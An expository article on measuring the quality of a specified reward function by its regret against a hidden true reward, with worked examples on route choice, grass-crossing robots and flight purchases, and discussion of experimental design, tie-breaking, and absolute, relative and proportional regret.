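# Testing a reward function by its regret against a hidden true reward

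## Specified rewards, true rewards and regret

A reward function is a formula that assigns a number to behaviour, higher for better. Designers write reward functions for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and for robot planning, where a program computes a course of action in advance. In both cases, the learning or planning algorithm, called the optimiser, searches for the behaviour with the highest score. The designer controls the behaviour only through the formula, so if the formula omits something the designer cares about, the highest-scoring behaviour may be bad.

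Most designers find faults in a reward function by watching the behaviour it produces. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% reported that they had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. For a more exact check, an experimenter fixes one reward function as correct (the true reward), hides it, and shows a designer only the behaviour it produces. The designer writes a reward function meant to produce that behaviour (the specified reward, which many papers call the proxy). The experimenter then calculates the regret, which is how much true reward the system loses by optimising the specified reward.

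### Environments, trajectories and features

In a car trip across town, the places the car can be are states, and the turns it can make are actions. The states, the actions and the probability of ending up in each state after each action make up an environment, M. The environment doesn't include a reward, so it doesn't make one route better than another. A Markov decision process, the usual formal object in this field, consists of an environment, a reward function and a number of time steps. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls a Markov decision process without its reward function a "world model".

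A trajectory, ξ, is the full sequence of states and actions in one run through the environment. To score it, the designer first reduces it to a few measurements, called features and written φ(ξ). In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) work through this step for a car trip. They begin with ordinary wishes such as avoiding traffic, avoiding tolls and driving smoothly, ask why each one matters, and arrive at time, cost, collisions and passenger discomfort. They then choose a measurement for each, using seconds for time, dollars for cost, peak acceleration or jerk for collisions, and a satisfaction score for discomfort. A reward function can go wrong at this step, before anyone chooses the weights, because a measurement such as peak acceleration is not the same thing as the collisions it represents.

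A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, which gives w·φ(ξ). Suppose the features are minutes, dollars of toll and the number of times the car brakes hard, and the true weights are w* = (−1, −1, −2). Each minute or dollar subtracts one point, and each hard braking subtracts two. The town has three routes.

| Route | Minutes | Toll ($) | Hard brakings | True reward |
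|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20 | 6 | 1 | −28 |
| Ring road | 30 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| City centre | 25 | 0 | 6 | −37 |

The motorway scores highest, so it is the optimal trajectory under the true weights, ξ(w*, M).

Shi and Knox justify using a weighted sum by repeating an argument that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made in 2000. According to this argument, linear rewards keep the computation feasible, and a designer who needs a nonlinear term can build it into a feature, for instance by squaring the minutes. People can also read the weights. The restriction is a problem when the features are badly chosen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a grid world that encodes terrain as red, green and blue values, where probably no weighted sum of the three numbers comes close to the true reward.

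With a linear reward, doubling every weight doubles every score but doesn't change the ranking of routes. Behaviour therefore depends only on the direction of w, not its length.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the question of choosing a reward function its formal shape. They start with a learning agent, a space of reward functions that the agent could receive, and a distribution over environments. To these they add a fitness function F, which assigns a number to the agent's whole history h in an environment. The best reward function is the one that makes expected fitness highest:

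best r = argmax over r of E[F(h)], where h is the history the agent produces when it learns from r in a randomly drawn environment.

Their best-known example is a simulated creature on a 6×6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the creature is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty creature cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each a different assignment of values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and compared the fitness the creature accumulated over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, later called the reward an agent learns from "internal" and the reward researchers score it with "objective", and showed that an agent with limited computing power can do better when the two differ.

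No fallible human appears in that account. A computer search finds the reward function, and the only limits are the agent's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the structure and moved the weakness to the designer. In their version a reward design problem has four parts:

- the true reward r*;
- an environment M̃, the one the designer has in mind;
- a set of reward functions from which the designer may choose;
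- a model of the agent, which gives the probability of each trajectory once the agent has a particular reward function in M̃.

The designer's aim is to choose a reward function under which the agent's trajectories score well on r*. (Readers who go between the two papers should watch the asterisk. In the 2009 paper it marks the best reward to give the agent. In the 2017 paper it marks the true reward, the counterpart of the earlier fitness function.)

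The list includes M̃ because designers write reward functions for the situations they have thought of. In the 2017 paper, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her training map contains grass and dirt but no lava, so any weight on lava would produce the same behaviour there, and she has no chance to notice that hers is wrong. On a map with lava, the robot may drive straight through it. To address this, the paper treats Alice's formula as evidence about the true reward and infers a range of candidates from it.

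### Regret

Regret is the true reward of the best possible behaviour minus the true reward of the behaviour that the specified reward produces:

Regret(w̃, M) = w*·φ(ξ(w*, M)) − w*·φ(ξ(w̃, M))

Both terms use the true weights w* to score trajectories. The specified weights w̃ only determine which trajectory, ξ(w̃, M), the optimiser returns. If the optimiser is exact, regret is never negative, and it is zero whenever the returned trajectory is as good as the best one under w*. Researchers also average and rescale the difference between the two terms in various ways.

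Now let four designers each write weights for the trip.

| Specified weights | Resulting route | True reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, 0) | City centre | −37 | 9 |
| (−10, −10, −20) | Motorway | −28 | 0 |
| (−1, −1.4, −2) | Ring road | −30 | 2 |
| (−2, −1, −5) | Motorway | −28 | 0 |

The designer in the top row forgot about braking, which leads to a regret of nine points. The designer in the second row multiplied every true weight by ten. These weights look like the worst of the four sets when compared one by one with the true weights, but their regret is zero.

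The angle between w̃ and w*, which ignores their lengths, does not reliably predict regret either. The weights (−1, −1.4, −2) lie about 8 degrees from the true ones and give a regret of two points, while (−2, −1, −5) lie about 14 degrees away and give zero regret. The motorway beats the ring road only narrowly under the true reward, so a small error about tolls is enough to reverse the choice, while a larger error in another direction leaves it unchanged. Regret also depends on the environment as well as the reward function. If the city centre closes to traffic, the designer who forgot about braking gets the motorway (−26 against −30 under the specified weights) and has zero regret.

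Some researchers do score the gap between formulas. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines misalignment as the average absolute difference between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the agent visits. Applied to whole trips, that measure gives 12 for the designer who forgot about braking and 252 for the one who multiplied by ten. The measure is meant for a learning algorithm to reduce during training, and it may work well enough for that if the two formulas share a scale. But it wrongly ranks the reward function that leaves out braking above the one multiplied by ten.

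Other studies score behaviour differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava. Booth and colleagues ask, yes or no, whether the optimal behaviour under the written reward matches the optimal behaviour under the task's real metric. Regret has the advantage of measuring how large the mistake is. A yes-or-no test would fail both the ring road and the city centre, although one has a regret of two points and the other nine.

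### Who holds the true reward

Computing regret requires w*, which appears in both terms of the formula, but reward functions are a concern in the first place because designers cannot write w* down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines the true reward as one that expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, is unknown to the agent, and is too complex to codify exactly. Regret can therefore seem computable only by designers who don't need it, since anyone who could write w* down would simply give it to the optimiser and have nothing to test.

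The difficulty goes away if one person writes the reward function and another, who holds the true reward, computes the regret.

In the main experiments on this subject, the experimenter knows the true reward, w*, and hides it from participants. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, explain that they needed a ground truth to score anything, and that asking participants to follow their own preferences would not have supplied one. So they showed participants the trajectory that a ground-truth reward produces, asked them for a reward function that would produce the same behaviour, and measured regret on 100 randomly generated environments outside the training set.

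Studies differ in how much of the metric they hide and from whom. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners chose reward functions on behalf of a supposed domain expert and saw 12 trajectories that the researchers had ranked using the task's metric. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a common pattern in which people are taught the metric, and it is hidden only from the algorithm that processes their answers. Booth and colleagues hid nothing and gave 30 experts the metric for a version of the hungry-and-thirsty task, yet 53% wrote reward functions whose optimal behaviour departed from it. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have encoded the task exactly. Some experts may have avoided such a sparse reward because they were also trying to get an agent to learn well, but the result suggests that concealment doesn't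 explain everything that goes wrong in these studies.

Experiments can establish how well people turn a goal into a reward function with a given tool, and whether one way of working leads to less regret than another. But because the experimenter picks w*, they cannot establish that it resembles the goals people bring to real tasks.

A program can also take the designer's place, with w* as an input. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) draws true weights at random from a sphere, then corrupts the reward by adding a bonus to three transitions. It tunes the bonus until the optimal policy (the rule for choosing actions that scores highest under the corrupted reward) falls in the bottom quarter of policies by true return. The three faulty rewards led to policies at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles.

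A simulation of this kind can show how a method performs under an error the researchers know exactly, over as many cases as they like, but it is not evidence of how often people make that error. The errors here are severe because the researchers designed them to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose Alice is also simulated, concede that their model of a designer's mistakes is simple and leave systematic bias and studies with human subjects to later work.

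Usually, nobody can write the true reward. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore exclude every metric that requires a ground-truth reward, because they cannot assume one is available. They check instead whether a reward function ranks pairs of trajectories the way a domain expert does. A good score shows agreement with the expert on those pairs, but it does not measure how much true reward the optimised behaviour loses, and that behaviour may be unlike any in the sample. Experiments with a hidden reward still help indirectly. If one method of writing rewards led to less regret when the experimenter knew the true reward, that is some reason to use it when nobody does, and the reason is stronger the more the new task resembles those in the experiment.

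All of this takes for granted that a true reward exists, even if it is out of reach. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what that requires of a person's preferences. Four conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice:

- the person can compare any two prospects, if only to be indifferent between them;
- the preferences contain no cycles;
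- mixing the same third possibility into both options, with the same probability, does not change which one the person prefers;
- for any prospect ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

Preferences that meet all four conditions correspond to a numerical score for whole histories. A fifth condition allows that score to be broken down into rewards for single steps. It concerns how strongly the person prefers one future to another when the same step comes before both. Bowling and colleagues extend the result to the case where the preferences belong to a designer and a separate agent does the learning.

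Regret needs only the first four conditions, since it compares scores for complete trajectories. The fifth matters to the designer, who usually has to supply a reward step by step. The first condition is already demanding, because someone may have no settled view on how much passenger comfort to give up for a slightly lower risk to pedestrians. This is different from being indifferent between the two, and it means that no w* represents what the person wants and there is no regret to compute. Experimenters who stipulate the true weights avoid this problem, but designers working on real tasks may meet it often.

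## Choosing the true reward and showing its optimal trajectory

The experimenter first chooses the true weights, w*. A planner computes the optimal trajectory ξ(w*, M) in each training environment M, and the experimenter shows the designer these trajectories on a screen, but not the weights. The screen also has controls for the designer's own weights, usually one slider per feature, and a simulator that draws the trajectory those weights produce. The designer adjusts the weights until the simulated trajectory matches the optimal one.

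Ratner and colleagues ran this procedure in two settings. In a grid world with five kinds of terrain, participants saw the path that the true reward produced on each of five maps and adjusted the weights to reproduce it. In the other, a simulated robot arm moved around a table, a vase and a person. Participants used four sliders to weight the arm's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. After changing a weight, they could simulate the arm's new path and compare it with the target path.

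Choosing w* takes some care, because the optimal trajectory shows a trade-off only in environments that force one. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) studied how well people learn a self-driving car's priorities by watching it. They point out that a car alone on a highway keeps its lane and drives at the speed limit however it weighs efficiency against distance from other cars, so a viewer learns about that trade-off only when there is traffic. They therefore looked for scenes in which their simulated car, whose weights made it not overly cautious about other vehicles, had to merge, brake or deal with a tailgater.

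### Features, tolerance and what is on the screen

Each extra feature gives the designer another weight to set. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared ways of explaining a reward function to people, and found that more features were associated with a higher workload and poorer understanding. Ratner and colleagues used only five features on the grid and four for the arm. They also chose their main set of grid maps so that no map contained every terrain, much as no single drive includes every kind of weather and road. If a map lacks a terrain, the slider for that terrain has no effect there, like Alice's weight on lava.

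Supplying the sliders tells the designer which features matter, so the experiment cannot detect badly chosen features. Huang and colleagues similarly assume that their viewers know the relevant features and lack only the weights.

Labels can reveal part of the answer, since most people will guess that a robot should avoid mud before they see it move. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people to predict the behavior of a delivery taxi that loses reward for driving through mud and gains it for passing recharge stations. She drew the mud as yellow squares and the stations as green hexagons, so participants had to rely on what the taxi did.

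The experimenter must also decide how close a match has to be. On a grid, the designer can reproduce the target path cell for cell. An arm moves through continuous space, where two paths almost never coincide, so the experimenter needs a distance d between trajectories and a tolerance ε. One distance Huang and colleagues use is the average gap between the two trajectories' states at each time step. A small average gap does not guarantee a small loss of true reward, because a three-centimetre deviation that hardly matters in open air may matter a great deal next to a vase.

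Finally, the designer may see the training environments together or one at a time. Ratner and colleagues tried both with the same five maps. In joint design, participants saw all five maps together and looked for one set of weights that reproduced every target. In independent design, they saw the maps separately and wrote new weights for each, and an inference step then combined the results.

### The feasible reward set

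For a displayed trajectory ξ in environment M, Ratner and colleagues define the feasible reward set as

F_ε(M, ξ) = { w : d(ξ, ξ(w, M)) ≤ ε }

A designer can test whether weights w belong to the feasible set by computing their optimal trajectory in M and checking whether it lies within distance ε of the displayed one. In discrete environments, Ratner and colleagues set ε to zero. A designer who wants to use the same weights in several environments needs weights that belong to the feasible set of each environment.

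Suppose a robot's penalty is its number of steps plus g for every grass cell it crosses, and the true value of g is 1. The designer knows this formula but not the value of g. In every environment, the direct route has 4 steps and crosses 3 grass cells, while the detour avoids the grass and its length varies between environments.

| Environment | Detour | True cost, direct / detour | Optimal route | Values of g that give this route |
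|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (displayed) | 6 steps | 7 / 6 | Detour | above 2/3 |
| 2 (displayed) | 10 steps | 7 / 10 | Direct | below 2 |
| 3 (held out) | 8 steps | 7 / 8 | Direct | below 4/3 |

The direct route has a total penalty of 4 + 3g. In environment 1, where the detour's penalty is 6, the designer sees the robot take the detour, so 6 is less than 4 + 3g and g is greater than 2/3. Any g above 2/3 produces the same detour, including 10 or 1,000. In environment 2, where the detour's penalty is 10, the robot crosses the grass, so 4 + 3g is less than 10 and g is less than 2.

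A designer who picks g = 1.5 matches both displays perfectly. But in environment 3, that value gives the direct route a penalty of 8.5, so the robot takes the eight-step detour. Under the true reward, the detour has a penalty of 8 when 7 was possible, a regret of one point. The designer could not have discovered this by studying the two displays more closely or running the simulator on them for longer.

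Showing environment 3 as well would lower the upper limit on g from 2 to 4/3. Longer stretches of grass give tighter limits. If the direct route crosses ten grass cells, showing one environment where the detour is eight steps longer and another where it is twelve steps longer would place g between 0.8 and 1.2. The regret from the remaining error is at most the error in g multiplied by the difference in grass cells between the two routes.

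For any linear reward, each comparison with an alternative trajectory limits the weights in the same way. If the experimenter displays ξ as optimal, and ξ′ is another trajectory the robot could have taken, then

w·(φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0

In environment 1 the features are steps and grass cells, the weights are (−1, −g), and the detour's features minus the direct route's are (2, −3). The inequality becomes −2 + 3g ≥ 0, which again gives g a lower limit of 2/3 but now allows a tie. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, call the set of rewards under which a demonstration remains optimal its behaviour equivalence class. Apart from ties, this class is the feasible set with ε = 0. All-zero weights satisfy every such inequality because they score all trajectories equally. Lee and colleagues rule them out by requiring the weight vector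 to have length one.

Lee and colleagues also choose what to show next to correct a mistake the viewer would probably make. Their robot loses three points for crossing mud and one for each action. It first takes two extra actions to avoid the mud, so a viewer can infer that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two actions. That viewer may now expect the robot to take a four-action detour as well, so the best next display is a map where the robot drives through the mud instead.

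The same ambiguity affects algorithms that infer rewards from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because many different weights can produce the same observed behaviour. It cites a 2022 proof that what the algorithm learns will transfer when the environments have sufficiently different dynamics (formally, linearly independent transition matrices), even if the algorithm never fully identifies the true reward.

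### Teaching the rule, or marking the better clip

An experimenter could avoid the ambiguity by explaining the scoring rule to participants and hiding it only from the algorithm. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes this approach. Some researchers give participants an incentive to score well, either in addition to explaining the rule or instead of explaining it.

The delivery task in that paper shows how much teaching this can take. Participants drove a van around a grid, gaining 50 for reaching the destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep, 1 for each ordinary road cell and 2 for each brick cell. The researchers expressed these amounts in dollars to avoid jargon, and participants drove through practice maps that each taught one or two points of the rule. After judging 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, they answered seven comprehension questions. Of 143 people,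 58 scored too low, and another 35 at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The researchers discarded the data from these 93 people and kept the other 50. Some of the 93 may have been inattentive rather than confused, but either way an experimenter cannot assume that people know a rule because they have had a lesson on it.

Teaching the rule works well when participants provide preferences or demonstrations. It works less well when they write reward functions, because a designer who has learned that brick carries a penalty of 2 can simply enter 2, although many of Booth and colleagues' experts failed to do the equivalent. The study of reward explanations found that stating the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity tested. Stating it directly helps someone who wants people to understand a robot, but in an experiment about recovering hidden weights, it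 does most of the task for the participants.

A third method is to show pairs of clips and mark the one that the true reward favours. The practitioners in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* had something similar, a set of 12 ranked trajectories. A marked pair gives the designer one inequality of the kind above. An optimal trajectory implies many, since no available alternative scores higher, but the designer has to work out what the alternatives were, whereas a pair shows one. Neither clip has to be optimal, so the experimenter can build a pair around any trade-off. If the experimenter marks a path with 4 steps and 4 grass cells as better than a grass-free path with 9 steps, the designer can conclude that g is below 5/4.

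Short clips can lead viewers to misunderstand why one is better than another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of two driving clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because it leaves out the crash. The second is better if viewers judge each clip by how far it falls short of the best possible driving from its starting point. In the delivery study, people's 1,812 judgements fitted this second method better than a simple sum of rewards.

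An experimenter who marks clips by summed reward could therefore mislead viewers. Clips that start in the same state and run to the end of the task are safer because, if actions have no random effects, summed reward and regret favour the same clip.

### What people learn from watching

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) warns that inspecting trajectories is a poor way to predict a system's behavior across varied contexts. Huang and colleagues tested this. They recruited 191 people online and showed them a simulated car driving optimally in a series of highway scenes. Participants then looked at six new scenes, each with four possible trajectories, and picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which counted for them if they were right and against them if they were wrong. The researchers excluded 30 people who failed an attention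 check from the analysis.

Different groups watched different scenes, which a program had selected using different models of how a viewer reasons. One model assumes that the viewer reasons perfectly and discards any weights under which the displayed trajectory is not exactly optimal. A single scene was enough for that viewer, because every other set of candidate weights would have produced at least a slightly different trajectory. Real viewers did better with scenes chosen for someone who discards weights only when their optimal trajectory looks clearly different from the one displayed (p = 0.025). Huang and colleagues had picked this model as the best of five using the same participants' scores, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The result is still plausible. If people cannot see small differences between trajectories, a display that leaves a perfect reasoner with one possible reward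 may leave them with many.

Performance depended on whether viewers had seen the car merge both in front of and behind another car. Those who had only seen it merge behind tended to think it always would, and they did worse on a scene where merging in front was optimal than people who had seen no merging at all. Showing more examples did not help by itself, as the correlation between the number of examples and performance was 0.03. When the researchers counted examples of the right choice as helpful and one-sided examples as harmful, the correlation with performance was 0.83.

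In the grass example, a designer who has seen only environment 1 can logically conclude only that g is above 2/3. But if people treat grass as Huang and colleagues' participants treated merging, many will conclude that the robot always goes around it. Environment 2 gives an upper limit on g and shows them that the robot will sometimes cross the grass.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether showing both choices would improve learning. Thirty-three people watched eight randomly drawn scenes, and 63 others watched sets that covered every driving strategy. Covering the strategies with randomly chosen scenes did not significantly improve learning over the random set. Covering them with scenes chosen for an imperfect viewer produced a barely significant improvement (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Experimenters have good reason to show both sides of a trade-off, but the size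 of the benefit is uncertain.

Testing people as they learn appears to help too. Lee and colleagues alternated demonstrations with tests in which people predicted the robot's path. People who got one wrong saw the correct path and then another demonstration aimed at their mistake. Regret in participants' test answers was 43% lower than with a baseline method. A designer with a simulator gets similar feedback, since bad weights produce a visibly wrong path, but only for the environments the simulator shows.

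Harder examples are not always better. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), choosing demonstrations with viewers' likely beliefs in mind improved performance on difficult tests but reduced it on easy ones. Lee and colleagues suggest the lessons may have moved too quickly past the early concepts. A method for summarising behaviour, published in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), also selects demonstrations to suit a viewer's current beliefs, and assumes the viewer updates those beliefs by Bayesian inference. That assumption needs testing on people, because the choice of viewer model mattered so much in the driving study.

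Narayan had participants watch incorrect demonstrations and correct them to match the robot's actual behaviour. Seeing the errors and explaining their own predictions aloud helped participants remember the behaviour over time. Those who predicted it best reasoned from the robot's actions back to its priorities, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. Designers need to reason the same way to infer reward weights from a displayed trajectory.

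But predicting a robot's behaviour and writing down its reward weights are different skills. Huang and colleagues did not ask participants for weights because they did not expect people could write them down. They argue that viewers need only a qualitative sense of the trade-offs to anticipate what a robot will do. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose testing both kinds of knowledge. They would have people describe how the robot decides, select and weight its features, pick the best of several trajectories, and produce the best trajectory themselves, which is the only task scored by regret.

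Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, later ran a human-subject experiment on four measures of how well a person's reward function agrees with a robot's. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that vary together, found two components: agreement about features and weights, and agreement about behaviour. Results from studies of viewers may therefore not apply to designers. A person may learn to predict the car but still set the sliders badly, or may match every target by moving sliders but have little idea what the robot would do elsewhere.

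### When designers have to imagine the target

The main objection to this procedure is that real designers are not shown a target trajectory. They have to imagine what the robot should do before they can notice that it is doing something else. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave reward design without a displayed target to future work. They argue that, without the target, participants would have had different ideas of success. One person might want the arm to stay ten centimetres from the vase and another thirty. Their weights should then differ, but scoring both against a single w* would count the difference in taste as an error by at least one of them.

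This is a good defence of an experiment that compares two ways of writing rewards, since participants work towards the same target in both conditions. It does not support using the resulting regret to estimate how badly designers do in ordinary work. That estimate could be too low, because participants are shown the desired behaviour and so cannot imagine it wrongly.

The measured regret could also be too high. A person who minds one grass cell exactly as much as one step can tell that an eight-step detour is too long in environment 3. The participant who chose g = 1.5 has no such preference and sees only two pictures, which fit many values of g. Some of the regret in these experiments therefore comes from information the display left out. An experimenter can estimate how much by drawing weights at random from those that match every display and computing their regret in held-out environments.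 In the grass example, if g is equally likely to be anywhere between 2/3 and 2, half the draws exceed 4/3 and lose a point in environment 3, so the average regret is half a point before a designer sets any weights.

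## Computing regret and making it comparable

Once a designer has settled on weights, the experimenter computes regret in a test environment M in four steps:

1. Run the optimiser on the specified weights w̃ in M to obtain the trajectory ξ(w̃, M).
2. Score that trajectory with the true weights, which gives w*·φ(ξ(w̃, M)).
3. Run the optimiser on w* in the same environment and score the result with w*, which gives the highest true reward available there.
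4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the score in step 3.

The experimenter repeats this in N environments and takes the mean:

Mean regret = (1/N) · Σᵢ Regret(w̃, Mᵢ)

Step 3 doesn't involve the designer, so the experimenter can do it once per environment and reuse the result for every participant. A negative regret means the optimiser missed the best trajectory in step 3.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, give an example with only one decision. A program buys plane tickets for a designer, again called Alice, who wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her true cost is

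price + 5 × stops + 3 (if the flight is overnight)

Alice includes terms for price and stops but forgets the overnight term. Both flights in her training environment leave during the day, so she has no reason to notice. Later the program has to choose among three new flights, A, B and C.

| Flight | Price ($) | Stops | Overnight | Specified cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, first | 6 | 1 | No | 11 | 11 |
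| Training, second | 7 | 0 | No | 7 | 7 |
| Test, A | 6 | 0 | Yes | 6 | 9 |
| Test, B | 8 | 0 | No | 8 | 8 |
| Test, C | 10 | 1 | Yes | 15 | 18 |

With costs, regret is the true cost of the chosen flight minus the lowest true cost on offer. In training, the program buys the $7 flight, which also has the lowest true cost, so regret is zero. In the test, it buys A at a true cost of 9 when B would have cost 8, so regret is 1.

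The mean over both environments is 0.5, but the training environment makes the formula look better than it is, because Alice adjusted her weights until the program behaved well there. Mindermann and colleagues therefore computed regret on 100 unseen environments, as Ratner and colleagues did.

### When several trajectories tie

Suppose the test also includes flight D, a daytime nonstop for $6. A and D both have a specified cost of 6, so the program has no basis for choosing between them. A's true cost is 9 and D's is 6, so regret is 3 if the program buys A and zero if it buys D. If the program takes the first tied option it finds, as many do, sorting the flights differently would change the regret by $3.

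To deal with ties, an experimenter can assume that the optimiser picks the tied trajectory with the highest true reward (best-case regret), assume that it picks the one with the lowest (worst-case regret), or take the mean over all the tied trajectories (average-case regret). When flight D is available, these give regrets of 0, 3 and 1.5.

Best-case regret is too lenient to use alone, because all-zero weights make every trajectory tie and so always have a best-case regret of 0. For the original flights A, B and C, these weights have an average regret of 3.67 and a worst-case regret of 10. The worst case is the safer figure when the experimenter doesn't know how the optimiser will break ties, and the average is reasonable when it breaks ties at random.

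Ties deserve this attention because they occur where a reward function has gaps. A designer who leaves out a feature creates a tie between any two trajectories that differ only in that feature, as A and D do. A wide gap between best-case and worst-case regret therefore means that the specified reward leaves an important choice open. (Ties under the true reward are harmless, since step 3 needs only the highest score and not the trajectory that earned it.)

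The computed regret can still depend on how ties are detected and broken. Because computers round numbers, the experimenter should treat trajectories as tied if their specified scores differ by less than a small tolerance, and report that tolerance. Breaking ties "at random" can also mean different things. If a robot can turn left onto one tied route or right onto two others, choosing uniformly among the routes gives each a probability of one third, while choosing uniformly between the turns gives the left-hand route a probability of one half.

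### Policies that involve chance

Some optimisers return a policy that chooses its actions with certain probabilities, and many environments are unpredictable too. The specified weights then lead to a distribution over trajectories instead of a single one. The experimenter replaces each score with its expected value:

Regret(w̃, M) = max over π of E[w*·φ(ξ) | π] − E[w*·φ(ξ) | π(w̃)]

Here π(w̃) is the policy the optimiser produces from the specified weights, and the first term is the expected true reward of the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines regret this way for agents that observe a faulty version of the true reward. The definition fixes a starting state and a time limit, and changing either can change the regret.

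In the flight example, suppose the program chooses each flight with a probability proportional to exp(−specified cost). This rule, called a softmax, makes flights with a lower specified cost more likely without ruling out the others. The program buys A 88% of the time, B 12% of the time, and C almost never. Its expected regret is 0.88, slightly less than before, because it sometimes buys the right flight by chance.

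A softmax also gives tied trajectories equal probability, so it averages over ties automatically. But it can have regret even when the reward function is perfect. If Alice had remembered the overnight term, the same program would still buy A 27% of the time, with an expected regret of 0.27. The experimenter should therefore also run the optimiser on w* and report its regret, since the designer did not cause this regret. A softmax's regret also depends on the length of w̃. Multiplying every specified weight by ten makes it almost always choose the flight with the highest specified reward, although the ranking of flights stays the same.

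### Absolute and relative regret

The regret of 1 in the flight example is an absolute regret, measured in the units of the true reward. Alice's true cost counts a dollar of price as one point, so her forgotten term costs her the equivalent of one dollar. Absolute regret is easy to understand, but its units are arbitrary. If Alice multiplied her true cost by ten, she would rank the flights the same way, but the regret would be 10. Turner (2022) objects to absolute regret for this reason in the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

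Relative regret divides the loss by the best achievable value. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) uses a version for costs. In the paper, a robot learns a user's hidden weights by asking which of two paths the user prefers. Wilde and colleagues divide the true cost of the robot's path by the lowest possible true cost. For the flights, this ratio is 9/8, or 1.125. They call the ratio the regret when they choose which paths to show, so a perfect path scores 1, not 0. When they evaluate what the robot has learned, they subtract 1 and call the result the path error, which is 0.125 for the flights.

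Multiplying the true cost by ten does not change this ratio, since 90/80 equals 9/8. In work on database searches, *K-Regret Queries Using Multiplicative Utility Functions* (2016) similarly shows that if a utility function multiplies a record's attributes together, changing the units of any attribute does not affect the regret ratio. With a weighted sum, an experimenter who converts the prices from dollars to cents must also divide the weight on price by 100, or price will count 100 times as much relative to stops.

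Relative regret is unreliable because it changes when the same constant is added to every cost. If the airport charges every passenger $20, the true costs of A and B become 29 and 28, and the path error falls from 0.125 to 0.036, even though Alice still loses one dollar by taking A. If she has an $8 voucher for any flight, B's true cost is zero and the ratio is undefined. With a $10 voucher, the costs are −1 and −2 and the path error is −0.5, as though A were better than the best flight.

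The measure therefore makes sense only for quantities with a meaningful zero, such as distance travelled or fuel burned. Most true rewards in these experiments mix bonuses and penalties, and their zero point is arbitrary.

### Proportional regret

Turner proposes dividing by the range between the best and worst achievable values:

Proportional regret = (V* − V^π) / (V* − V^min)

V^π is the expected true reward of the policy under test, V* is that of the best policy, and V^min is that of the worst. To find V^min, the experimenter runs the optimiser on the negated true reward. If V* and V^min are equal, every policy has the same expected true reward, and Turner sets proportional regret to zero.

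For the flights, the best true cost is 8, the worst is 18 and the program's choice costs 9, so proportional regret is (9 − 8)/(18 − 8), or 1/10. If Alice multiplies every cost by ten, it becomes 10/100, which is still 1/10. If she adds $20 to every flight, the constant cancels in both subtractions. In general, replacing the true reward R with mR + b, where m is positive, multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by m, and b cancels.

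Turner adds the constant b to the reward for every state, and his policies run forever, so all of them gain the same total. But in a task that ends when the robot arrives, an extra point per step rewards the robot for taking longer routes. The new reward function may then have a different optimal trajectory, so regret measures need not stay the same.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the range V* − V^min is the largest regret any policy could have in that environment. Proportional regret is thus a policy's regret as a fraction of this maximum, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) applies the same rescaling in a different learning problem. It notes that multiplying by the range recovers the original units, so experimenters who report the range lose no information by rescaling.

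Proportional regret has a weakness, because it depends on options nobody would choose. If the airline adds a daytime nonstop seat for $108, the range grows from 10 to 100 and proportional regret drops from 0.1 to 0.01. If it cancels flight C instead, A becomes the worst remaining option and proportional regret rises to 1, even though Alice loses one dollar in each case. In robotics, the worst trajectory is often absurd, such as circling in lava until time runs out, and dividing by the resulting large range can make a serious mistake look negligible.

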